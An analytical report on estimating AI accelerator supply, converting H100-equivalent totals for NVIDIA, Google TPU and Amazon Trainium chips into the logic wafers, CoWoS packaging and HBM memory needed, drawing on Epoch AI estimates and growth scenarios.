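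The final step is to decide which chips Google bought. Suppose it spent the whole $12 billion on a single generation at the median price.

| Generation | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

Confusing v6es with v7s changes the number of chips almost threefold but the computing capacity by less than a fifth. Confusing v5es with v6es does the reverse, with a moderate effect on the number of chips and a threefold effect on capacity. This helps explain why the January 2026 revision of the TPU model, which moved Google to newer chips such as the v6e sooner, raised estimated capacity far more than the number of chips. (In the same revision, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin, which reduces the price per chip and so raises the count.)

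#### Checking the 2026 figures

Broadcom's revenue provides a rough check on the jump in shipments. Its AI chip revenue in the fiscal third quarter was $16.7 billion, up 54% on the previous quarter, and custom accelerators made up 73% of it, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代*. Broadcom had forecast a custom share of about 60% for the previous quarter. If that forecast was right, custom-chip revenue grew about 1.9-fold, which is consistent with 65% more chips at a price about 14% higher. The comparison is inexact because the revenue also includes the first shipments of OpenAI's own accelerator and Broadcom's quarters don't match calendar quarters.

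Google's share of the revenue is also becoming less reliable for estimating the number of TPUs, because it leaves out the chips Anthropic buys directly from Broadcom. Broadcom now ships v7s to both companies and expects Anthropic to be its largest custom-chip customer in 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028*).

Broadcom's revenue may not include some TPUs, since Google has brought in MediaTek as a second design partner. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* names MediaTek as the designer of the 8i, which is hard to reconcile with Broadcom's statement that it is shipping the chip. Both companies may have a role in it.

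The Next Web also reports that Google projects 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.7 million in the first three quarters, so the other 2.6 million would have to ship in the fourth quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. Either the projection was far too high, or it includes chips from other suppliers or counts something other than packages.

### The Trainium2 revision

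In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon announced that "1.4 million chips" had "landed". Epoch AI had overestimated the total by a factor of about 1.8, and it adopted Amazon's figure in March.

The original estimate relied on two large campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI put about 1.03 million Trainium2s there at the end of 2025. To get from these to a total, it had to estimate what share of Anthropic's Trainium2s were at the two sites (70% to 85%) and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used (60% to 90%). The extremes of those ranges give

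1.03 million ÷ 0.85 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.35 million

and

1.03 million ÷ 0.70 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 2.45 million.

A million chips at the two sites is therefore consistent with both Amazon's figure and Epoch AI's first estimate, and most of the error could have come from the number of chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's later simulation of this method gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range.

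Morgan Stanley's forecast, based on TSMC's packaging allocations, was closer. It predicted 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025, and adding Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000 for 2024 gives 1.4 million. The packaging data provided a check that didn't depend on guessing Anthropic's share, though one good result doesn't prove that such data are always better.

The revision also shows that Epoch AI's usual 1.5-fold margin of uncertainty can be too narrow for a company that discloses little. Applying that margin to 2.5 million would give a lower end of about 1.7 million, still well above Amazon's figure.

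Amazon's figure is also somewhat uncertain, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the date could be the end of December or early February. Epoch AI suggests an error of perhaps 10%. Its estimates for mid-2025 are hard to reconcile, because they put about 750,000 Trainium2s at the two campuses and total deliveries by then at about the same number, which would leave none for Amazon's other sites.

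The revision cut Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity by 44%, or about 0.7 million H100e. That is about 5% of the world total of 15 million H100e, so an error that was serious for an audit of Amazon has little effect on an audit of global supply.

### Cost per H100e

Dividing a company's spending by a standard price per H100e doesn't work as a substitute for chip counts, even though spending is easier to find. The table shows why, using Epoch AI's price estimates and the 8-bit rule.

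| Chip | What the price measures | Price per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | NVIDIA's price to buyers, 2024 | $12,200 | $81,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 | NVIDIA's price to buyers | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 | NVIDIA's price to buyers | $37,000 | $14,600 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Cambricon's price to buyers, 2025 | $8,500 | $33,000 |
| TPU v5e | Broadcom's price to Google | $2,700 | $13,600 |
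| TPU v6e | Broadcom's price to Google | $4,100 | $4,400 |
| TPU v7 | Broadcom's price to Google | $12,000 | $5,100 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon's own unit cost | $4,000 | $6,100 |

At these prices, $10 billion would buy about 0.7 million H100e in B200s or 1.9 million in v7s.

Most of the gap between those two chips comes from profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e, and that a v7 costs about $5,000, or $2,200 per H100e. But NVIDIA's customers pay almost three times as much per H100e as Google does. Google designs part of the chip itself and pays a margin only to Broadcom. Amazon does even more of the work in-house, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from TPUs. Neither Google's chip price nor Amazon's includes the full cost of its own engineers.

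The price of a TPU also depends on the buyer. An outside customer may pay Google's margin as well as Broadcom's. Epoch AI plans to use the average price across all buyers once its data include outside sales, so the recorded cost per H100e could rise even if Google's own cost does not. Customers who rent TPUs pay for them gradually, so their spending in any one year may be a small part of the hardware's cost.

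The advantage for an outside customer may be much smaller than the difference in chip prices. SemiAnalysis found that a v7 delivers up to 50% more performance per dollar than a B200 or B300 when all three run the same model in 8 bits. That comparison uses the total cost of ownership, which normally includes servers, networking and electricity as well as chips.

Spending forecasts are just as hard to convert to H100e. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double from about $58 billion in fiscal 2026 to $115 billion in fiscal 2027, but those figures include networking and OpenAI's accelerators. Even if Google and Anthropic doubled their spending on TPUs, they might not get twice as many H100e. The v7 costs about 16% more per H100e than the v6e, and after another increase of that size, twice the money would buy only 1.7 times as many H100e.

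## Wafers, packaging and memory behind one H100-equivalent

After converting an H100e total into packages, an auditor converts the packages into components. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a formula for each of the three components with limited production: logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM.

### The three conversions

With the number of dies per package written out, the formulas are

logic wafers = packages × dies per package ÷ (dies per wafer × logic yield × packaging yield)

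CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)

HBM in GB = packages × GB per package ÷ packaging yield.

Dies per wafer is the number of whole dies that fit on a wafer, working or not. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which leaves a circle 294 mm across. For a die with an area of S square millimetres, a common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ π × 147² ÷ S − π × 294 ÷ √(2S).

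The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that the wafer's edge cuts off. About 60 H100 dies, at 814 mm² each, fit on a wafer.

Logic yield is the share of those dies that pass testing. It is typically 50% to 85% on advanced processes, and lower for large dies because each is more likely to contain a defect. For the B200's dies, which are about the size of the H100's, Epoch AI uses a range of 40% to 70%, centred on 60%. At 60%, a wafer produces about 36 working H100 dies. Dean's estimate of 28 implies a yield of about 46%, which is possible but pessimistic. If 60% is right, Dean's figures overstate the wafers needed by nearly 30%.

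Packaging yield, the share of finished packages that work, appears in all three formulas because the dies and memory in a failed package can't be recovered. CoWoS-S, which uses a single silicon interposer, has a yield of 95% to 99%. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges and had lower yields at first. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 uses a yield range of 65% to 95%.

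The number of packages per CoWoS wafer depends on interposer size. Epoch AI estimates the interposer's dimensions by laying out the dies beside the HBM stacks, which measure 11 × 11 mm each.

Epoch AI also multiplies the HBM figure by a price per gigabyte, because public estimates give the size of the HBM market in dollars. This works only if the price comes from the same period as the market estimate. If memory prices rise by 20%, the market grows by 20% in dollars even when the amount of memory sold stays the same.

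### One million H100e of B200s

A million H100e is 400,000 B200s, each with two dies of about 800 mm² and 192 GB of HBM. About 62 such dies fit on a wafer. With a logic yield of 60% and a packaging yield of 90% (towards the top of Epoch AI's range, since CoWoS-L improved during 2025), the logic requirement is

400,000 × 2 ÷ (62 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 24,000 wafers.

If each die measures about 25 × 32 mm, two dies with four memory stacks along each side need an interposer of about 50 × 54 mm. A CoWoS wafer has room for 16 of these, so packaging takes

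400,000 ÷ (16 × 0.9) ≈ 28,000 wafers.

Epoch AI's cost figures support this layout. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000 and, by a different method, estimates that packaging one B200 costs about $1,100 (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). Dividing the wafer price by the packaging cost gives about 15 packages per wafer.

The memory requirement is

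400,000 × 192 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 85 million GB,

or about $1.3 billion at $15 per gigabyte.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world produced about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers, 640,000 CoWoS wafers and $35 billion of HBM in 2025. B200s totaling a million H100e would take 0.6% of the logic wafers, 4.3% of the CoWoS wafers and 3.7% of the HBM.

Uncertainty about yields affects some of these conversions much more than others. Across Epoch AI's ranges for the B200, the logic requirement varies from 19,000 to 50,000 wafers, because both yields affect it. The memory requirement varies less, from 81 million to 118 million GB. For an older chip with a mature packaging process, the memory figure is nearly exact.

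With the same logic yield and a packaging yield of 97%, a million H100s would need about 29,000 logic wafers, 34,000 CoWoS wafers and 82 million GB of memory. Using B200s to supply the same H100e therefore takes a sixth to a fifth fewer wafers, but no less memory.

### Components in each chip

The first table lists the contents of one package, before any losses. The CoWoS column is the share of a packaging wafer that one package takes up, so 3.3% means 30 packages fit on one wafer.

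| Chip | H100e, 8-bit rule | Logic area, mm² | Share of a CoWoS wafer | HBM, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 814 | 3.3% | 80 |
| H200 | 1 | 814 | 3.3% | 141 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 814 | 3.3% | 96 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 1,600 | 6.3% | 192 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 1,600 | 6.3% | 288 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | up to 800 | 2.3% | 32 |
| TPU v7 | 2.3 | up to 1,600 | 6.3% | 192 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | up to 1,300 | 3.8% | 96 |

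The memory capacities come from the makers' specifications, while most of the packaging figures are estimates from the layout method. The H200 has six memory stacks and the H100 has five, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress. The Hopper design has room for six, so the table lists the same interposer size for both chips, about 33 × 48 mm. The B300 has the same two large dies as the B200 and gets its extra memory from denser stacks.

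The custom chips are harder to estimate because their makers don't publish die areas. Google (2025) describes the TPU v7 as having two compute dies and eight memory stacks, the same arrangement as a B200. No die can be much larger than the H100's, so those two dies can contain at most about 1,600 mm² of logic. The v6e row assumes one die and two stacks, so its limit is 800 mm². If the real dies are smaller, the packaging shares will be a little lower too.

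Trainium2's packaging share is estimated by working backwards from Epoch AI's totals. Subtracting the other three designers' shares leaves Amazon with about 7% of the CoWoS supply in 2025, or roughly 47,000 wafers. Epoch AI's sales estimates and manufacturing lag imply that about 1.2 million Trainium2s were packaged that year, so about 26 must fit on a wafer. An interposer of that size with four memory stacks has room for at most about 1,300 mm² of logic. TechSearch International (2025) lists Trainium2 under CoWoS-R, which uses an organic interposer, while Epoch AI models it as CoWoS-S, so the yield may differ slightly from Epoch AI's assumption.

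Dividing each row by the chip's H100e value gives the components behind one H100e.

| Chip | Logic area per H100e, mm² | Share of a CoWoS wafer per H100e | HBM per H100e, GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 814 | 3.3% | 80 |
| H200 | 814 | 3.3% | 141 |
| H20 | 5,400 | 22% | 640 |
| B200 | 640 | 2.5% | 77 |
| B300 | 640 | 2.5% | 115 |
| TPU v6e | up to 860 | 2.4% | 34 |
| TPU v7 | up to 690 | 2.7% | 82 |
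| Trainium2 | up to 2,000 | 5.8% | 145 |

Even without the H20, memory per H100e varies more than fourfold, from 34 GB in a TPU v6e to 145 GB in a Trainium2. At about $15 per gigabyte, the $35 billion HBM market of 2025 amounted to about 2.3 billion GB. Before losses, that would be enough for 68 million H100e if it all went into TPU v6es, 30 million if it went into B200s, 20 million for B300s or 16 million for Trainium2s.

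The comparison between generations also depends on whether memory is counted per package or per H100e. The B200 has 2.4 times as much memory per package as the H100, but slightly less per H100e. Its memory per H100e is only about half that of the H200. Epoch AI attributes part of NVIDIA's growing use of HBM to the amount in each chip, citing the B300's 288 GB against the H100's 80 GB. That is 3.6 times as much per package but only 1.4 times as much per H100e, because the B300 is also faster.

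### The H20 and chips that never sold

A small H100e total can use a lot of chip supply if it consists of H20s. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's rated speed, but it uses the same large die and interposer, and 96 GB of HBM. Compared with a B200, an H20 uses about half as much of each component but has about one-seventeenth of the rated speed.

NVIDIA wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory after the US restricted exports in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates, from the cost of making an H20, that this was 600,000 to 700,000 chips. The midpoint, 650,000, is only about 98,000 H100e, but those chips contained enough HBM (62 million GB) and enough logic dies for about 325,000 B200s, or 810,000 H100e.

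Epoch AI estimates that the unsold H20s went through packaging between about October 2024 and February 2025, when CoWoS capacity was scarcest. At 30 chips per wafer, they took about 22,000 wafers, or roughly 9% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity over the two quarters.

(NVIDIA may have made some H20s from dies with too many faults to sell as H100s. Those would have used little extra silicon, but just as much packaging and memory. The H20's memory is also useful for running models, which its H100e value ignores.)

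Sales figures leave out the components in chips that a company has made but not sold. Reuters reported that NVIDIA had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Those chips contained nearly 100 million GB of HBM, about 4% of the year's supply. Epoch AI adds unsold chips to its count before calculating component use.

#### What a Hopper chip displaces

IFP argues that if supply is tight, making Hoppers for China means making fewer Blackwells for the US and its allies, because both generations use much of the same HBM, logic and packaging capacity. H200 export licences require evidence that the sales won't reduce the capacity available to US customers (Epoch AI).

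The amount of Blackwell compute that Hopper production displaces depends on which component is scarce. If logic dies are scarce, making a million H200s uses dies that could have made 500,000 B200s, worth 1.25 million H100e. If HBM is scarce, those H200s use enough of it for about 730,000 B200s, worth 1.8 million H100e. With B300s instead of B200s, the HBM-limited figure falls to about 1.2 million H100e, because each B300 uses much more HBM.

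### Who used the components in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest US designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic wafers. The split between the companies follows, with Amazon's packaging share calculated as the remainder.

| Designer | Logic wafers | CoWoS | HBM by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 7.4% | 59% | 69% |
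| Google | – | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | – | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | – | about 7% | 6% |
| All four | about 10% | about 87% | about 90% |

Google's share of packaging was much larger than its share of HBM, as expected, since most of its TPUs were v6es with 32 GB each. By contrast, NVIDIA's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while its share of packaging rose only from 53% to 59%.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The research firm TrendForce puts NVIDIA at 68% of HBM by value, and JP Morgan puts AMD at 52,000 CoWoS wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 55,000. The largest disagreement is over Google. JP Morgan attributes 96,000 CoWoS wafers to Broadcom in 2025, while Epoch AI attributes 81,000 to Google. Some of Broadcom's wafers may have gone into chips for other customers, such as Meta.

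#### Why the published shares differ

Epoch AI gives the four designers' share of logic wafers as 10%, 11% or 12% on different pages. The figures seem to differ mainly because Epoch AI varies which wafers it counts as available for the year's chips.

For the 12% figure, Epoch AI assumes that a logic die is made 16 weeks before the chip ships. For chips shipped in 2025, it therefore counts one-third of 2024's wafers and two-thirds of 2025's, a total of 3.2 to 3.5 million. The methodology behind the 10% figure uses a lag of 10 weeks and compares wafers used in calendar 2025 with the about 3.8 million made that year.

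The four designers spent about $7 billion on logic in 2025, enough for roughly 390,000 wafers at about $18,000 each. That is 10% of supply if the total is 3.8 million wafers, or 11% to 12% under the smaller supply estimate. The same difference in supply estimates helps explain why their share of packaging is over 90% on one page and 87% on the other. The older calculation, which gives the higher share, uses a total of 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers instead of about 640,000.

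The two calculations also treat inventory differently. The older one assumes that half of NVIDIA's unfinished chips have already received their memory and packaging, while the newer one assumes 70%.

The 11% figure, from the May 2026 announcement of the data, covers 2024 and 2025 together. The methodology's shares, 7.1% for 2024 and about 10% for 2025, average about 9%, so the 11% probably came from another version of the model. An auditor comparing years would get a more consistent result by taking both shares from the same page. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives yet another lag for logic, 12 weeks.

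### From packaging to memory

The tightest input changed within a few months. The next table shows the share of supply that the four designers used.

| Quarter | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging constraint eased because TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity quickly, from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. The four designers' share dropped to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed close to that for the rest of the year, even though they were using more wafers.

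Memory supply tightened partly because Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before US restrictions on exports to China took effect at the end of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks that month, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. These stacks made up a large part of the $2.65 billion of HBM that the four US designers did not use that quarter.

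The four designers' share of the HBM market rose from 64% to 85% the following quarter, mostly because other buyers bought less. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers' use of HBM rose about 15%, from $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion, while the market shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion. The larger increase in US demand came later in the year, with the B300 and TPU v7.

The quarterly shares are less reliable than the yearly ones. The 97% for the last quarter of 2025 depends on how much of NVIDIA's year-end inventory Epoch AI assigns to that quarter. A small error in estimated demand or supply could also push the 99% for packaging over 100%. Epoch AI doesn't count memory that Google and Amazon may have stockpiled, so the two companies probably use somewhat more HBM than it estimates.

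A share of supply is also only a rough guide to scarcity. Manufacturers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so once AI designers use nearly all of the output, they can't get more without new factories. Logic wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking chips. Epoch AI considers logic a softer constraint, even though TSMC's advanced lines were also busy, because AI companies could outbid other customers for existing capacity.

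#### Memory in the cost of a chip

Memory is also the largest component cost. Across the four designers' chips, its share rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic stayed at 13% to 14% (Epoch AI). If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the 63% could be 60% to 67%. If all the costs are wrong in the directions that shift memory's share most, it could be 54% to 73%.

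| Component | Spending, 2024 | Spending, 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 2.3x |
| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 2.1x |
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 2.6x |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 1.9x |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 2.4x |

The shift from the B200 to the B300 accounts for some of this. A B200's memory costs about $2,900, nearly half the chip's production cost. At the same $15 per gigabyte, the B300's 288 GB would cost about $4,300. Its logic silicon and packaging are much the same as the B200's, so memory makes up almost all of the extra component cost.

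### What changed in 2026

Memory remained scarce in 2026. In May, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and it expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

Component prices also rose. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), an Epoch AI analysis, reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for fiscal 2026 included about $25 billion for higher component prices. Meta raised its 2026 spending range by $10 billion, also citing component prices. These amounts cover more than HBM, but they show that spending can rise faster than the number of chips it buys. Dividing 2026 spending by 2025 prices would therefore overestimate the amount of memory bought.

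Packaging capacity was expected to keep growing, reaching 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. If TSMC expanded steadily towards the middle of that range, it could process about a million CoWoS wafers that year, over 50% more than in 2025.

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis' founder said the bottleneck keeps shifting and might be returning to chip manufacturing, according to Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026). He pointed to the supply of EUV machines, which print the finest circuits. He also said that HBM takes four times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for phones and other devices. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's forecast, since memory could stay short while logic chips also become scarce.

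#### Why 3 nm matters

The 10% share for logic combines TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm processes (the N5 and N3 families). NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, but Rubin moves to 3 nm, where the TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 already compete for wafers.

Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 2.4 million 5 nm wafers in 2025, but only 1.4 million 3 nm wafers. NVIDIA used about 280,000 advanced logic wafers that year, which was about 12% of the 5 nm supply. If those had been 3 nm wafers, they would have been 20% of the 3 nm supply. NVIDIA's share of all advanced logic wafers would have stayed the same, so it would not reflect the extra pressure on 3 nm supply.

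NVIDIA's use of logic wafers roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. If it doubled again and all of it moved to 3 nm, NVIDIA would need about 570,000 wafers a year. That would be about a third of the world's 3 nm output at the production rate of the last quarter of 2025. The share could be slightly higher, because SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC's 3 nm shipments to be 4% to 12% lower than Epoch AI does.

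Apple is the main competitor for that capacity. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers combined. To increase their share further, AI companies must either outbid a large customer like Apple, which needs the wafers for its own products, or wait for TSMC to build more capacity.

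## The same tenfold growth supplied in different ways

Suppose factories make 5 million H100e a year, all of them H100s, and later raise output to 50 million. The starting figure is Dean's estimate of world output in 2024, and AI 2027 forecasts that output will pass 50 million in 2027. The silicon, packaging and memory needed for this growth depend on which chips the factories make and how many H100e the forecaster counts each chip as.

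The component formulas need a few inputs. For the H100, take 60 dies per logic wafer, a logic yield of 60%, 30 packages per CoWoS wafer and a packaging yield of 97%. The first year's 5 million H100s then use

- 5 million ÷ (60 × 0.6 × 0.97) ≈ 143,000 logic wafers
- 5 million ÷ (30 × 0.97) ≈ 172,000 CoWoS wafers
- 5 million × 80 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 412 million GB of HBM.

### Ten times as many H100s

If the chip stays the same, every quantity rises tenfold. Factories make 50 million packages from 50 million dies, using 1.43 million logic wafers, 1.72 million CoWoS wafers and 4.1 billion GB of HBM. This requires 2.7 times the world's 2025 output of CoWoS wafers and 1.8 times its output of HBM, but only 38% of its output of advanced logic wafers.

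Reading "ten times the H100e" as "ten times the chips" assumes this route. For most newer chips, that assumption overestimates the number of packages needed, but it can underestimate the memory.

### B300s at their 8-bit rate

At 2.5 H100e each, 20 million B300s supply 50 million H100e. That is four times the number of packages in the first year. (The unrounded rating, 2.53, would lower the figures below by 1%.) Each B300 has two dies, so the number of dies rises eightfold, to 40 million.

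The memory figure needs a closer look. NVIDIA lists 288 GB per B300, in eight stacks of 12 layers each. A correction note on the same page mentions 12 stacks instead of eight, but that probably confuses stacks with layers, since 12 stacks of that height would hold 432 GB. With 288 GB each, 20 million B300s contain 5.76 billion GB. The first year's H100s contain 0.4 billion, so memory rises

4 (packages) × 3.6 (GB per package) = 14.4-fold.

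Packaging losses raise this slightly. With 62 dies per logic wafer, 16 packages per CoWoS wafer and a packaging yield of 90%, the B300s use 1.19 million logic wafers, 1.39 million CoWoS wafers and 6.4 billion GB of HBM. The memory multiple is then 15.5, because failed packages waste more memory on Blackwell's newer process than on the H100's.

Making B300s instead of 50 million H100s takes about a sixth fewer logic wafers and a fifth fewer packaging wafers, but 55% more memory. Together, the logic, packaging and memory cost more for the B300s, at about $141 billion compared with $108 billion for the H100s. These totals use Epoch AI's prices of about $17,500 for a 5 nm logic wafer and, for a CoWoS wafer, $12,000 with the H100's process or $17,000 with Blackwell's. They also assume that HBM costs $15 per gigabyte for both chips.

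### The same B300s at their 4-bit rate

If a forecaster instead rates each B300 at 7.5 H100e, based on NVIDIA's comparison of 4-bit with 8-bit operations, 50 million H100e takes only 6.7 million B300s. Those chips contain 13.3 million dies and use about 400,000 logic wafers, 460,000 CoWoS wafers and 2.1 billion GB of HBM. All of these are within the world's 2025 output.

But at 8 bits, 6.7 million B300s provide only 16.7 million H100e of capacity, and the figure is about the same at 16 bits. Output has grown 3.3-fold, and the other factor of three comes from changing the unit partway through.

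For models that run in 4 bits, 6.7 million B300s match the peak arithmetic of 50 million H100s but have only about a third of their total memory bandwidth (8 terabytes per second for each B300 and 3.35 for each H100). Even allowing for the smaller size of 4-bit numbers, the B300s could read only a little over half as many numbers per second as the H100s working in 8 bits.

### TPU v7s or Trainium2s

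A TPU v7 equals 2.33 H100e, so this route takes 21.5 million packages, slightly more than the B300 route. The package layout is similar, so packaging takes 1.38 million wafers, almost the same as for B300s. Memory comes to only 4.2 billion GB because each package holds 192 GB and the packaging process is more mature.

The v7's die area isn't public, but it would need at most about 1.19 million logic wafers. That is 31% of all advanced logic wafers made in 2025, but 84% of those made at 3 nm, the process the v7 needs.

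Trainium2 is by far the most demanding route. At 1.5 chips per H100e, 50 million H100e would take 75 million packages, 15 times the starting number. These would need about 3.0 million CoWoS wafers and 7.4 billion GB of HBM. They would also need 3.3 million logic wafers if each package has two 650 mm² dies, the largest that would fit on an interposer of the estimated size. Amazon had landed only about 1.4 million Trainium2s by early 2026, so 50 million H100e are unlikely to be supplied this way. The calculation still shows why NVIDIA's component figures are unreliable for a total that includes many Trainium2s.

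### A mix close to the 2026 market

The world's AI chips come from several designers. NVIDIA accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and by early 2026 the B300 made up most of the compute it sold, according to Epoch AI. In the mixed route, B300s therefore supply 65% of the 50 million H100e.

The other 35% is split in proportion to Epoch AI's estimated shipments for the first quarter of 2026, converted to H100e: 310,000 TPU v7s, 131,000 TPU v6es and 390,000 Trainium2s. This makes TPU v7s 23% of the total, TPU v6es 4% and Trainium2s 8%.

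| Chip | Share of H100e | Packages, millions | HBM, billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 65% | 13.0 | 4.2 |
| TPU v7 | 23% | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| TPU v6e | 4% | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Trainium2 | 8% | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100% | 26.1 | 5.8 |

Trainium2s supply 8% of the computing capacity but 23% of the packages. These shares rely on Epoch AI's revised estimate of 335,000 Trainium2s in the last quarter of 2025, down from 575,000 in its January table. Scaling up the first-quarter projection by the ratio of the old count to the new one would raise Amazon's share of the capacity from 8% to about 12%.

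The mix leaves out AMD and the Chinese designers, and Google's share had probably grown by the autumn. It is still close enough to show that the B300s, which use 72% of the memory, largely determine the result.

### Rubins

Under the 8-bit rule, one Rubin counts as 8.8 H100e, so supplying 50 million H100e takes 5.7 million Rubins, only 14% more packages than the initial 5 million H100s.

Each Rubin package has two compute dies and eight stacks of HBM4, a newer type of memory, according to TechSpot. Tom's Hardware puts the package's memory at 288 GB, the same as a B300's. If the dies, interposer and yields are also like the B300's, the Rubins need about 340,000 logic wafers, 390,000 CoWoS wafers and 1.8 billion GB of HBM. Dean forecasts a larger Rubin, with 2.4 times the H100's area, which would raise the number of logic wafers by about a fifth.

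Much of this gain is specific to 8 bits and below. At 16 bits a Rubin is worth only 4 H100e, so the same tenfold growth would take over 12 million packages and about 4 billion GB of HBM, nearly as much memory as 50 million H100s need. Dividing NVIDIA's 4-bit rate for running models by the H100's 8-bit rate would instead make each Rubin worth 25 H100e. Two million Rubins, fewer than half as many chips as in the first year, would then appear to supply all 50 million H100e.

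Like the B300, Rubin is slow at 8-bit integer arithmetic. Wccftech lists it at 250 trillion operations per second, an eighth of the H100's rate. By that rating, 50 million H100e would take about 400 million Rubins.

### The routes side by side

Figures in brackets are multiples of the starting year's value. The last column gives the input that each route would use most of relative to its 2025 world supply, and the amount used as a multiple of that supply.

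| Route to 50 million H100e | Packages, millions | Dies, millions | Logic wafers, millions | CoWoS wafers, millions | HBM, billion GB | Most strained input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year (5 million H100e) | 5 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.41 | CoWoS, 0.3 |
| H100 | 50 (10×) | 50 (10×) | 1.43 (10×) | 1.72 (10×) | 4.1 (10×) | CoWoS, 2.7 |
| B300, 8-bit rate | 20 (4×) | 40 (8×) | 1.19 (8.3×) | 1.39 (8.1×) | 6.4 (15.5×) | HBM, 2.7 |
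| B300, 4-bit rate | 6.7 (1.3×) | 13.3 (2.7×) | 0.40 (2.8×) | 0.46 (2.7×) | 2.1 (5.2×) | HBM, 0.9 |
| TPU v7 | 21.5 (4.3×) | 43 (8.6×) | up to 1.19 (8.3×) | 1.38 (8.1×) | 4.2 (10×) | CoWoS, 2.2 |
| Trainium2 | 75 (15×) | 150 (30×), assumed | up to 3.3 (23×) | 3.0 (17×) | 7.4 (18×) | CoWoS, 4.6 |
| 2026 mix | 26 (5.2×) | 50 (10×) | 1.37 (9.6×) | 1.51 (8.8×) | 5.8 (14×) | HBM, 2.5 |
| Rubin, 8-bit rate | 5.7 (1.1×) | 11.4 (2.3×) | 0.34 (2.4×) | 0.39 (2.3×) | 1.8 (4.4×) | HBM, 0.8 |
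| World supply, 2025 | – | – | 3.8 | 0.64 | 2.3 | – |

The HBM supply figure comes from dividing a $35 billion market by a price of $15 per gigabyte. All the supply figures cover world output, including what phones and other products use.

Packaging is the most strained input for the H100, TPU v7 and Trainium2, and memory is the most strained wherever NVIDIA's newer chips dominate. Logic is never the most strained, although the supply of 3 nm wafers would be tight for the TPU v7.

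Supply has grown since 2025. TSMC's capacity is expected to reach about 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, or 1.2 million a year, but five of the seven routes require more than that. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market reached $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At that pace, a year's supply would be about 3 billion GB, less than half of what the B300 route requires at the 8-bit rate.

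### Which assumption matters most

The next table varies one assumption at a time in the B300 route. The yield ranges are those Epoch AI uses for the B200, and the memory range runs from the B200's capacity to the B300's.

| Assumption | Range | Logic wafers, millions | CoWoS wafers, millions | HBM, billion GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | – | 1.19 | 1.39 | 6.4 |
| Logic yield | 70% to 40% | 1.02–1.79 | 1.39 | 6.4 |
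| Packaging yield | 95% to 65% | 1.13–1.65 | 1.32–1.92 | 6.1–8.9 |
| Memory per package | 192 to 288 GB | 1.19 | 1.39 | 4.3–6.4 |
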